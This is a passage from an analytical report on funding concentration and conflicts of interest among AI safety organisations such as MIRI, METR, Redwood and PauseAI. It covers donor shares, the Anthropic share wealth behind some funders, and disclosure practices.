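If the 350 donors gave equal amounts, each supplied about 0.15% of the fundraiser, and their squared shares add up to 0.0008. SFF's squared share is 0.470², or 0.2211, which brings the sum to 0.2219 and the effective number of donors to 1/0.2219, or about 4.5. Including the 2026 gifts adds two donors but lowers the effective number to 2.4, because the squares of the three large shares add up to 0.613² + 0.178² + 0.098², or about 0.418, and the 350 donors add almost nothing.

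The donors did not give equal amounts, but this makes little difference. If one of them had given $500,000, the effective number for the fundraiser would be 4.1, and the figure including the later gifts would still round to 2.4.

More concentrated funding has not reduced MIRI's freedom in the short run. The fundraiser and the two gifts, together with the $10 million it expected to have left, bring its reserves to about $26 million, more than three years' expenses at $8 million a year. Without Moskovitz's money it would have had about $16 million, which was its target, so it can offend him and still carry out its plans for 2026. The risk to its freedom will grow if it uses his money to hire people whose salaries its other donors could not pay.

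MIRI did not explain in its announcement why Moskovitz made the gift. MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, he and Tuna moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

### Whether money drove the turn to public warning

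MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI said it had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time, while the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky had been *TIME*'s most-read page for a week.

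The order of events suggests that donors did not cause this change. The largest gifts arrived in 2020 and 2021, when MIRI was still known for research, and it changed strategy without knowing whether its research donors would support anything else. It thought the new work might be harder to fund, or might be easier because the argument was simpler. Most of the money given since the change came after MIRI had published a bestselling book and shown what the new strategy looked like.

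But the earlier gifts made the change possible, because MIRI could live on its reserves while it decided what to do next, and then spend another year hiring. An organisation that needed a successful appeal every year would have had to tell its donors in 2021 that its main research had failed and that it had no replacement. The last part of the anonymous cryptocurrency gift became available in 2025, when MIRI's main project was the book. Because the donor is anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether they approved of the new direction.

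The same freedom meant that MIRI did not have to convince any funder. In the strategy update, staff member Lisa Thiergart dissented, arguing that MIRI could contribute more through research, including technical work on safety standards, than through philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A funder who provided half the budget and agreed with her might have changed the outcome.

The case that money influenced the 2017 research programme is somewhat stronger. In 2016, Open Philanthropy criticised MIRI's mathematical work and said that impressive results in machine learning could help it win a renewal. Yet MIRI had announced a machine learning agenda in May 2016, before it received the first grant. In 2017, Open Philanthropy rewarded logical induction with a larger grant, although that result came from the older mathematical agenda that MIRI was moving away from.

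### The dispute over reporting to donors

In 2024 a reader complained that MIRI's year-end update contained barely any details of what the organisation had done. A member of its communications team agreed, said much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and thought donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal.

MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal described its book, policy work and budget at some length, but one reader wanted a list of outputs and costs for the previous several years. The reader understood that MIRI had kept some research secret for fear of helping people build dangerous AI, but argued that such secrecy, while it might be acceptable to large private donors, was a poor way to raise money from the public.

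A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that secrecy was not the main reason. MIRI wanted the flexibility to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without exhaustively justifying every one. If it had to show a short, clear path from each project to a result, it would neglect work whose value was harder to demonstrate. It wanted donors who would accept many failures and an occasional great success. The employee thought that people who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less, and did not blame them.

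The reader replied that other organisations also change direction and still have to explain themselves to donors who care about effectiveness. The reader then asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, and what each had cost. The employee named the early mathematical research and the book as successes, and called the failed research push a good bet that had produced essentially nothing. The employee was vaguer about costs, saying that MIRI pays for a core administration and draws on a shared pool for projects that seem worth doing. The employee could offer little from past projects that would help an outsider judge future ones.

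The employee is right that speculative work is hard to judge in advance, and Open Philanthropy struggled to do it even with a dozen reviewers. But the reader was mostly asking about the past, and MIRI could publish what it spent on a failed project without promising anything about the next one. It has done far more than that for a single funder. By Open Philanthropy's account, MIRI's staff put several times as much effort into the 2016 review as charities usually do. A donor of $5,000 could not justify asking for that much work, but one public report would serve all 350 such donors.

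Choosing donors who ask for little also weakens accountability over time. Donors who want more evidence leave, as the employee invited them to, and those who remain are the least likely to demand an explanation. MIRI does publish its strategy, its budget projections and some of its failures. But after Moskovitz's gift, it could lose every donor from the 2025 appeal and still have enough money for about three years, so those donors have little power to insist on more information.

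## METR and the donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic

Moskovitz's gift to MIRI paid for a campaign against the kind of AI development that makes his Anthropic shares valuable. Those shares are more awkward when the recipient's job is to judge Anthropic. In September 2026, a post with nearly 5 million views claimed that they indirectly supported METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models.

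METR measures what AI systems can do without human help and studies whether they might take actions nobody intended. It also checks what developers say about the risks of their own models. METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports or security between October 2025 and November 2026. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what the researchers publish. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may then tell readers what kind it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

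### What METR accepts and refuses

METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does not charge for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

The companies do give METR free use of their models, for which they normally charge by the token, a small unit of text. METR calls these free tokens "significant". It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the companies subsidise work that METR would otherwise pay for. METR discloses the subsidy but not its value, so outsiders can't compare it with the donations METR receives.

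*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, argues that METR depends on access more than on money. METR could buy tokens to test a model that is already on sale, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one, and no law requires the developer to grant it. A company that disliked METR's findings could decline to invite it back.

METR's rule on gifts from AI company employees has become stricter. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said it was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. She listed such gifts and free model access as examples of conflicting incentives. According to *Why donate?*, METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

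METR's donation ban depends on where donors work, not on what they own. An Anthropic engineer with $10,000 of shares can't give METR $50, but the ban would not stop a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares from giving it millions. Pooled funds are another grey area. METR accepts money from Longview's pooled funds, and an Anthropic employee who gave to such a fund would not have directed the gift to METR if the fund's managers chose where it went.

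METR's first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share at about $17 million of the roughly $38 million raised for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR also acknowledges support from Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard and Sijbrandij foundations, Astralis, the UK's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street, as well as funding recommended by SFF.

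In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, far more than it had been asking for. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said each main area of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026.

METR's list of supporters has no sums or dates, so readers cannot use it to calculate the largest-donor share or the effective number of donors. Other organisations disclose more. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the month and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the $68 million Coefficient recommended for Epoch over three years, so it is probably one year's payment. Readers cannot check METR's funding in this way, which is unfortunate because METR has to defend itself against claims about who pays it.

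### The September 2026 allegation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and named METR as an example. A few days later the writer Kevin Bass called for Congress to investigate. Bass (2026) argued that METR could not be a real third party because it depended on the rising value of Anthropic stock. The table lists the steps in his argument.

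| Bass's claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | Moskovitz confirms that he and his wife had shares | Documented |
| The shares went to Good Ventures | Moskovitz says they are in "our foundation" | Probable |
| They make up most of its portfolio | Estimates of the stake and one tax filing | Doubtful in September 2026, possible since the listing |
| Good Ventures pays for the groups that fund METR | Moskovitz helps to finance SFF, which has recommended grants to METR | Partly documented |
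| METR therefore can't afford to harm Anthropic | None that shows METR changing a finding | Inferred |

Protos, which did not check Bass's claims, quotes Moskovitz's reply in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*: "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." This answers the charge that he was enriching himself, but not Bass's main point, because a donor who cares about his causes will still want his foundation's shares to rise so that it has more to give away.

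Alexander Berger replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. But Coefficient advises Good Ventures, so the conflict remains. One commenter raised another objection to Berger's reply, pointing to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient's grants while at Anthropic.

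Forbes described the recipient of the shares as a non-profit vehicle without naming it, while the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* called it Moskovitz's charity. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't show whether it received them, because it lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private investments under general headings, and Anthropic was still a private company.

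Bass's claim that the shares are most of Good Ventures' portfolio can be roughly checked. Forbes estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion of assets in its filing. If that figure excludes the whole stake, the shares would be 7.7 / (10.1 + 7.7), or 43% of the total. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of November's listing, they would be worth $12 billion, or 54%. Bass's claim, made in September, may therefore have only become true by November, assuming that Good Ventures holds the stake, that Forbes's upper limit is the true figure and that nobody has sold any shares.

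The payment to METR is the least well documented step. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient among its supporters, though it says it has many others. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR became a separate organisation in December 2023. SFF is a more recent possible route, because Moskovitz is paying about 46% of its 2026 main round. Some of his money would reach METR if METR received a grant in that round.

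SFF also connects METR to another Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn, SFF's main donor, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. METR openly credits SFF's recommendations, so this connection requires less guesswork than the one in Bass's post. But it shows only that one of METR's funders invested in Anthropic, because the size of the grants and Tallinn's current holding are unknown.

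METR says in its conflict-of-interest policy, which Protos quoted, that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Bass's claim that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" is therefore wrong unless METR is lying. METR also says it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", but its list of names can't prove that it has met this aim. Protos added to the confusion by doubling the $71 million committed over six months to get "$142M" a year. Funders may pay those commitments over several years, and the six months were unusually good, so the next six may not match them.

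Even if Good Ventures did support METR heavily, the share price alone would give METR little reason to be lenient with Anthropic. Suppose Good Ventures accounted for half of the $71 million committed to METR, half of its assets were Anthropic shares, and a damning METR report permanently cut Anthropic's value by 10%. Good Ventures would be 5% poorer. If it reduced all its grants in proportion, METR would lose about $1.8 million, or 2.5% of its commitments. If Good Ventures took offence and stopped funding METR, the loss would be $35.5 million, so METR has more reason to worry about offending Good Ventures than about reducing the value of its shares.

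Bass also accused the same funders of paying for alarming journalism about AI through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. These payments are much better documented. Coefficient's records show two direct grants totalling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says it doesn't let donors control its reporting. Bass further claimed that Anthropic benefits commercially from all this, but that would require evidence about Anthropic's intentions, which can't be established from the grants.

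Two days after Bass's post, Gyges (2026) published a more persuasive criticism that relied less on where METR's money came from. It raised problems that even a perfectly diverse set of donors would not solve. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff for the job and pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

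### Redwood's clearer dependence on Coefficient

Redwood's reported $36 million grant of November 2025 came from Coefficient, so the funder does not have to be inferred. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described Redwood as running on that grant. Most of the money Coefficient gives is Moskovitz's, though some of this grant may have come from other donors.

Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had assets of $6.5 million, enough for 27 months at that rate. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents the fall as a sign of fragility, but it may partly reflect accounting, since a charity can record a multi-year grant in the year it is promised. But the $36 million is more than twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024, and using it to grow would leave Redwood with many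 more salaries to pay if Coefficient stopped funding it.

Redwood's best-known recent work examined OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. Anyone who thinks Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic influence its grantees should therefore worry that Redwood will be too harsh on OpenAI as well as too gentle with Anthropic. The same concern applies to METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face breach. There is no evidence that either was unfair to OpenAI, but a severe finding about OpenAI does not prove independence from a donor that owns part of Anthropic.

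Stan argued that outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how highly investors value them. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. A serious accident could make the shares fall, leaving donors with less to spend just when the public most wanted an investigation. A collapse in the shares could be harmless if it happened because AI progress had stalled, since there might then be less to investigate.

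### What Anthropic's owners have promised

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Associated Press reported, in an article carried by KSL, that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. If 1% of that went to AI safety in a single year, it would equal about 60% of the total in Manifund's estimate for 2026.

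Little of this money has reached a non-profit. The table shows the state of each promise as of the listing. The last two values in the middle column are calculated from the valuation.

| Source | Value at the listing price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | A promise, with no recipients named in the pledge |
| Staff gifts of shares | No published total | Some given, but most shares still restricted |
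| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | A plan to set aside 5% of the company's shares |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's stake | Up to $12 billion | Already in a non-profit |

The value of a pledge can change greatly before anyone gives any money. In early 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that the same seven pledges would be worth $37.8 billion. Their value had almost tripled by November, and it could fall just as easily. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

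Employees have a stronger incentive to act early because Anthropic matches their gifts of shares with more shares. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that early hires could get a 3:1 match, so a gift of $100,000 would bring another $300,000 from the company. Anthropic says about half its staff take part in donation matching. It had 5,300 employees at the listing, but many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

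Many of these gifts may first go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by a charity for a donor. The donor can claim a tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. Such a gift is more binding than a pledge because the donor can't take it back, but an AI safety organisation can't use the money to hire anyone until the donor recommends a grant. If the account still holds Anthropic stock, the size of that grant also depends on the share price.

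Anthropic will own its Public Benefit Fund outright. The fund will be a limited liability company, not a charity, so it can donate to non-profits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Transferring shares to the fund won't give anything to outsiders until the fund makes payments. Anthropic has suggested helping with AI's effects on jobs as one use. It expects to keep much of its AI safety research inside the company, so independent safety groups may get more from its founders and staff than from the fund.

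Anthropic's founders may not give much to AI safety. One of them plans to donate to a US government savings programme for children, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Anthropic's employees also care about global health and animal welfare. Under its present rule, METR would have to refuse gifts from anyone who still works at the company.

The money expected from Anthropic employees already affects small donors. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reasoned that if much more money will arrive next year, a dollar given now is worth more than one given then. An organisation may need $20,000 to survive until spring, and a year later a newly rich employee may offer it fifty times as much. The reasoning fails if the money doesn't come or goes to other organisations, but a small donor risks little by acting on it. Kaufman also thought this money would be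 safer to accept than FTX's, because employees had earned their shares legitimately and nobody would demand the money back.

### Ten donors with one source of wealth

An organisation could attract many Anthropic employees and appear to have escaped dependence on a large donor. Suppose ten people each give it a tenth of its income, so that its effective number of donors is 10. If seven of them owe their wealth to Anthropic shares and the other three have unrelated fortunes, there are only four sources of wealth, with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The formula for donors works equally well for sources:

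effective number of wealth sources = 1 / (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9

The organisation is about as well protected from a collapse in its funders' wealth as it would be with two equal donors. If Anthropic's shares halve and each donor gives in proportion to their remaining wealth, the organisation loses 35% of its income.

Diversifying would make the organisation much less dependent on Anthropic. If the seven donors each sold half their Anthropic shares and put the proceeds in a different, unrelated investment, only 35% of the organisation's income would still depend on Anthropic. Another 35% would come from seven sources of 5% each, and the other three donors would still supply 10% each.

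| Donors' wealth | Effective donors | Effective wealth sources | Income lost if Anthropic's shares halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated sources, one of them Anthropic | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| Seven donors hold only Anthropic shares | 10 | 1.9 | 35% |
| The seven diversify half of their wealth | 10 | 5.9 | 17.5% |

In practice, investments are rarely unrelated. Someone who sells Anthropic shares to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use, will probably still lose money if enthusiasm for AI fades. Adding the OpenAI Foundation as a funder would have the same problem. Even SFF's two main donors may be less independent than they look, because Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic.

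The effective number of wealth sources also leaves out whether donors make decisions independently. Seven employees may hold the same shares but have different views, so an organisation that displeased one of them could keep the other six. A single donor with seven different investments would score much better on this measure, yet could end all the funding alone. Judging an organisation's independence therefore requires counting both the donors and the sources of their wealth.

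### Whether shared wealth weakens criticism

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how shared wealth could weaken criticism without anyone intending it. In this scenario, employees of AI companies become rich and give to organisations whose approach makes sense to them. Groups that help the companies manage risk would grow, while groups that want binding limits on the companies would struggle to find money. After several years, the field would be full of sincere people who had never softened a finding, but the most critical groups would have closed or never started.

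Anthropic recognised part of the problem in its safety policy of February 2026, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. An evaluator with no Anthropic shares could still have good reason to please donors who hold them. Transformer quoted a forum user who predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

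*Who Funds the Watchdogs* examined SaferAI, an organisation that scores companies on their safety practices. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, as a suspicious reader would expect, but it has also downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. METR likewise published the new vulnerabilities it found in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. These examples show that such organisations can criticise Anthropic in public, but not whether the criticism would have been stronger with different donors.

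Donors can reduce the conflict by selling their Anthropic shares. Once Good Ventures or an employee has moved the money into a broad mix of investments, bad news about Anthropic no longer makes the donor much poorer. The listing makes selling far easier, though most employees will have to wait until at least spring 2027. Donors may not want to sell, however. When Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, buyers reportedly had trouble finding sellers because many employees expected the price to rise. Selling also does not remove conflicts that come from friendship or loyalty.

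Another defence is that employees often disagree with their employer and with each other. Some joined Anthropic because they were frightened of AI, and may be happy to fund criticism of the company. This is plausible for individuals, and Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is an example from an investor. The defence is weaker for staff as a group, because people who thought Anthropic's work indefensible would mostly not have joined or would have left. Those who remain are likely to disagree more about how the company should behave than about whether it should exist.

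Refusing the money also has drawbacks. METR's founder explained that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers, and that rising pay at those companies makes recruitment harder. An evaluator that turned down every donor with a connection to AI might have nobody able to understand the models. METR's $71 million suggests that a well-known organisation can refuse employees' gifts and still grow. A new group without METR's reputation may not have that choice, and a limit like the one Lightcone wants, about 40% of income, may be more realistic than a ban.

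The work could also go to organisations with fewer scruples about payment. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. A grant from a shareholder's foundation makes an evaluator less directly dependent on the company it judges than payment from the company does, and an evaluator with several such grants can withstand the loss of one.

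## PauseAI and political groups for which the donor's identity matters

A political group often wants donors with a stake in the result, unlike an evaluator such as METR, whose ideal donor has none. Gifts from these donors show that the people a law would affect care about it. Coefficient Giving wants political groups to have backers who fit their party or country, so it usually advises donors on gifts they make separately instead of pooling their money in a central fund, which would hide where each dollar came from.

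PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in the development of the most advanced AI, held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. A few thousand small gifts from Belgian voters might have given her that, but a large cheque from a foreign billionaire would not have.

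A donor's employer can matter as much as where the donor votes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. Yet OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). Because these donors worked at OpenAI, Brockman's allies would have found it hard to describe them as ignorant of AI or hostile to it.

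Press coverage linking Washington advocacy groups to their funders may have made it riskier for prominent people to support federal policy work, according to a supporter of one such group who works in government relations. The supporter suggested this when the group was about to close for lack of money, and thought small donations might help to offset the effect.

### How US law divides political money

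American law treats political money differently depending on who receives it. These are the main federal rules for four kinds of recipient:

| Recipient | Tax deduction | Limit per donor | Permitted political work | Names its donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Yes | None | Limited lobbying, no support for candidates | Usually not |
| Advocacy group, or 501(c)(4) | No | None | Unlimited lobbying, elections only as a secondary activity | Usually not |
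| Super PAC | No | None | Unlimited election spending, independent of candidates | Yes |
| Candidate's campaign | No | $7,000, counting primary and general election | Anything that helps the candidate win | Yes, above $200 |

Most AI safety money goes to charities. Money for advocacy groups is scarcer because many donors live abroad, want the tax deduction or are nervous about politics. Charities can still lobby. Under a test that many charities choose, a charity may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying. A charity with a budget of $440,000 could spend $88,000, of which at most a quarter, $22,000, could go towards urging the public to contact legislators. Unpaid time doesn't count towards the limit, so a charity with many volunteers can lobby far more than one that has to pay its lobbyists.

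The cap on gifts to candidates makes the number of donors decisive. If the cap is c and the campaign raises T, no donor's share can exceed c/T. The squared shares then add up to at most c/T, which means that

effective number of donors ≥ T / c

A campaign that raises $1 million from individuals must therefore have an effective number of donors of at least $1,000,000 / $7,000, or about 143. No other organisation in these examples has such a legal guarantee. A rich donor can still give $1 million to a super PAC that supports the same candidate, but the candidate can't control how the super PAC spends it.

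### Who pays for PauseAI

PauseAI appears to rely on small gifts. Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023 as an online group of volunteers, and it now has national groups in more than fifteen countries. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 appeal by its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and colleagues.

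Most of that money seems to have come from one donor. PauseAI says it received €422,961 (about $486,000 at $1.15 to the euro) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and also makes grants. FLI's *2025 Grants* doesn't describe a grant to PauseAI, but it covers only some of that year's grants.

PauseAI's total income can only be estimated. It expected its money to last four more months and said it needed at least $300,000 a year to survive, so it probably had about $100,000 left. Adding this to the $600,000 gives an income of at most $700,000 since 2023. FLI's share was then roughly 70%, and the effective number of donors could not have been much above 2, no matter how many people gave €10. If PauseAI was spending more than the minimum it needed, it had more money left and FLI's share was somewhat lower.

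PauseAI has asked small donors for modest sums. In December 2025 it sought €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month for a year, and other donors promised to match the gifts. FLI's contribution was twenty times that goal. Some national groups rely more on their supporters. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and PauseAI UK raised about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members, according to Manifund's *Core funding for PauseAI UK*.

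PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, started with small donors. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, written in late 2024, Elmore recalled that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people who didn't need a tax deduction had let her leave her job and organise full time. She also had a grant from Lightcone's Lightspeed round. SFF then gave PauseAI US several early grants but nothing in SFF's main 2024 round, which left the organisation with money only until the end of that year.

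A public fundraiser on Manifund's website helped to fill the gap. It raised $100,000, enough to fund PauseAI US for more than a third of 2025, according to Manifund's *PauseAI US*. Tax records can make such funding look more concentrated than it is. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, which draws on American tax filings, lists a single funder that gave $100,000 in 2024. That funder is the charity behind Manifund, which was passing on other people's gifts.

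When Elmore wrote *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she had a projected budget of $440,000, three staff and a goal of raising $1 million in 2026. She named the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SFF among "many funders", and thought her funding was more diverse than that of most effective altruism charities and gave her more control over her mission than they had. FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026), published that May, records a grant of $200,000, which would be 45% of her projected budget or 20% of her fundraising goal.

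| | PauseAI | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Under $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026 | $440,000 projected for a year |
| Largest known gift | €422,961 from FLI | $200,000 from FLI |
| Appeal to individuals | Goal of €21,000, December 2025 | $100,000 raised for 2025 |
| Money sought | $300,000 to $3.5 million a year | $1 million in 2026 |

Small donors may have provided most of PauseAI US's funding in its first year or so, but not most of PauseAI's. The two organisations have different leaders and often disagree about tactics, yet both would suffer if the Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed its priorities. FLI currently has little need to please donors. Its *Finances* page counts more than 1,500 donations since 2014 but highlights a large, unconditional gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. In 2025 FLI did little fundraising and covered the gap between its income and spending from endowment-like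 funds. A good part of PauseAI's income therefore probably comes indirectly from Buterin, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who also gave $4.4 million to MIRI.

PauseAI's leaders know this is a weak position. With $1 million a year, they would hire a fundraising director so that PauseAI was "never again one grant away from closing". Ordinary supporters could in principle keep it open. About 200 people apply to volunteer every month. If all 2,400 applicants from one year gave $10 a month, PauseAI would have $288,000 a year, almost the $300,000 it needs. Most volunteers give time instead, and some may have no money to spare. PauseAI also plans to give volunteers small grants for community projects.

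Elmore is free to offend possible donors, much as Habryka was after Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone. She accused people in effective altruism of protecting AI companies, and when one reader warned that she was driving away sympathetic people, she replied that they could not threaten to withdraw support they had never given. She also claimed that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund her because it served Anthropic's interests, but gave no evidence. Another reader pointed out that a funder may turn down a group because it strongly opposes the work or because the group fell just short of its standard for funding. Elmore may still need donors from this community, as some people had given to PauseAI US after reading her answers there the year before.

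### What PauseAI's members can decide

PauseAI's supporters have no formal vote on how it spends their money. It is a *stichting*, a Dutch foundation, and under Dutch law a foundation cannot have members as an association does. An unpaid board of three (Meindertsma, a treasurer and a secretary) controls the money, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. PauseAI tells applicants that the Organizing Director and the chief executive decide who gets the small grants.

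PauseAI has become more centralised as it has grown. Until late 2025, about twenty people shaped its direction, with a different mix of them at each meeting. A small paid team has replaced them, and senior volunteers and leaders of national groups now advise it through a council. National groups choose most of their own activities, but PauseAI can withdraw their right to use its name and is taking control of the websites and social media accounts they depend on.

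A vote might change what PauseAI campaigns for. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about human extinction than about other complaints against AI. The Australian group still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians. If its members controlled the budget, they could reasonably ask it to spend more on campaigning about jobs or data centres. FLI's money may therefore help PauseAI keep to its original purpose, though a movement that claims to speak for the public would be more convincing if the public governed it.

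Volunteers have more leverage than most small donors, because PauseAI can't run protests or write to politicians without them, but they need information to use it. When PauseAI said in its 2026 appeal that its money would run out in October, one reader asked whether local organisers knew, since they were giving their time to an organisation that might soon close. Published accounts would also help. PauseAI's first financial year ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and it allowed itself another six months to report on it. An early donor could have waited more than two years to see how PauseAI had spent the money.

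### Anonymous donors and OpenAI's subpoenas

Disclosure is harder for PauseAI UK, because many potential donors will give only if their names aren't made public. Some work for AI companies and fear retaliation. Others support political candidates and don't want the industry's super PACs to notice them. But an anonymous donor could also be an investor who wants the group to attack a particular company, or someone betting that AI shares will fall.

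PauseAI UK decided to accept gifts from donors who want to remain publicly anonymous, as long as it knows who they are. Anyone who gives more than £1,000 must provide a name and country. Donors who give more than £10,000 must also explain where the money came from and say whether they have large investments in AI, and the board must approve the gift. The group treats a recommendation from a major donor adviser much like a gift. This is a sensible check on hidden influence, but outsiders have to trust a four-person board that includes the group's director. The director admitted that it was a little embarrassing for a campaign built on public support to have supporters who won't be named.

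Opponents can try to obtain such information through the courts. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring plan, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena several non-profits that had criticised the plan. It demanded documents about their funding and any links to Musk. The recipients included Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and the Midas Project, which monitors whether AI companies keep their promises.

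OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and other groups had opposed the restructuring around the same time. Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were working together. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that Musk did not fund Encode. He objected that OpenAI had also asked for private communications about a California AI safety bill, and accused it of using the case to intimidate critics. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, also denied that Musk funded his group and said OpenAI could have just asked. The subpoena to his group also sought records of its conversations about the restructuring with journalists, politicians and former OpenAI employees.

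OpenAI had a reasonable case for asking Encode about Musk, since Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit. It had much less reason to ask about a state bill. Even an innocent organisation has to pay lawyers to answer, and a group with a few hundred thousand dollars a year will feel that cost far more than OpenAI. Funders may also keep away. One small campaign group, which started with around $25,000, had already heard that its confrontational work was too great a legal and reputational risk for some institutions. It relied mainly on individuals.

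A group with many small donors is harder to portray as one rich man's project, but it might have to name those donors to prove they exist. Publishing only large gifts, as Epoch AI does, would answer most suspicions about Musk and protect small donors' privacy. A critic could still misleadingly link Musk to PauseAI through FLI, because he paid for an early grant programme there, although FLI's later wealth came from other sources.

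### Anthropic's restricted gift to Public First Action

Public First Action is a much richer advocacy group that supports AI safeguards and works with both American parties. Anthropic gave it $20 million in early 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Many news reports had assumed it would help elect friendly candidates in that year's congressional elections.

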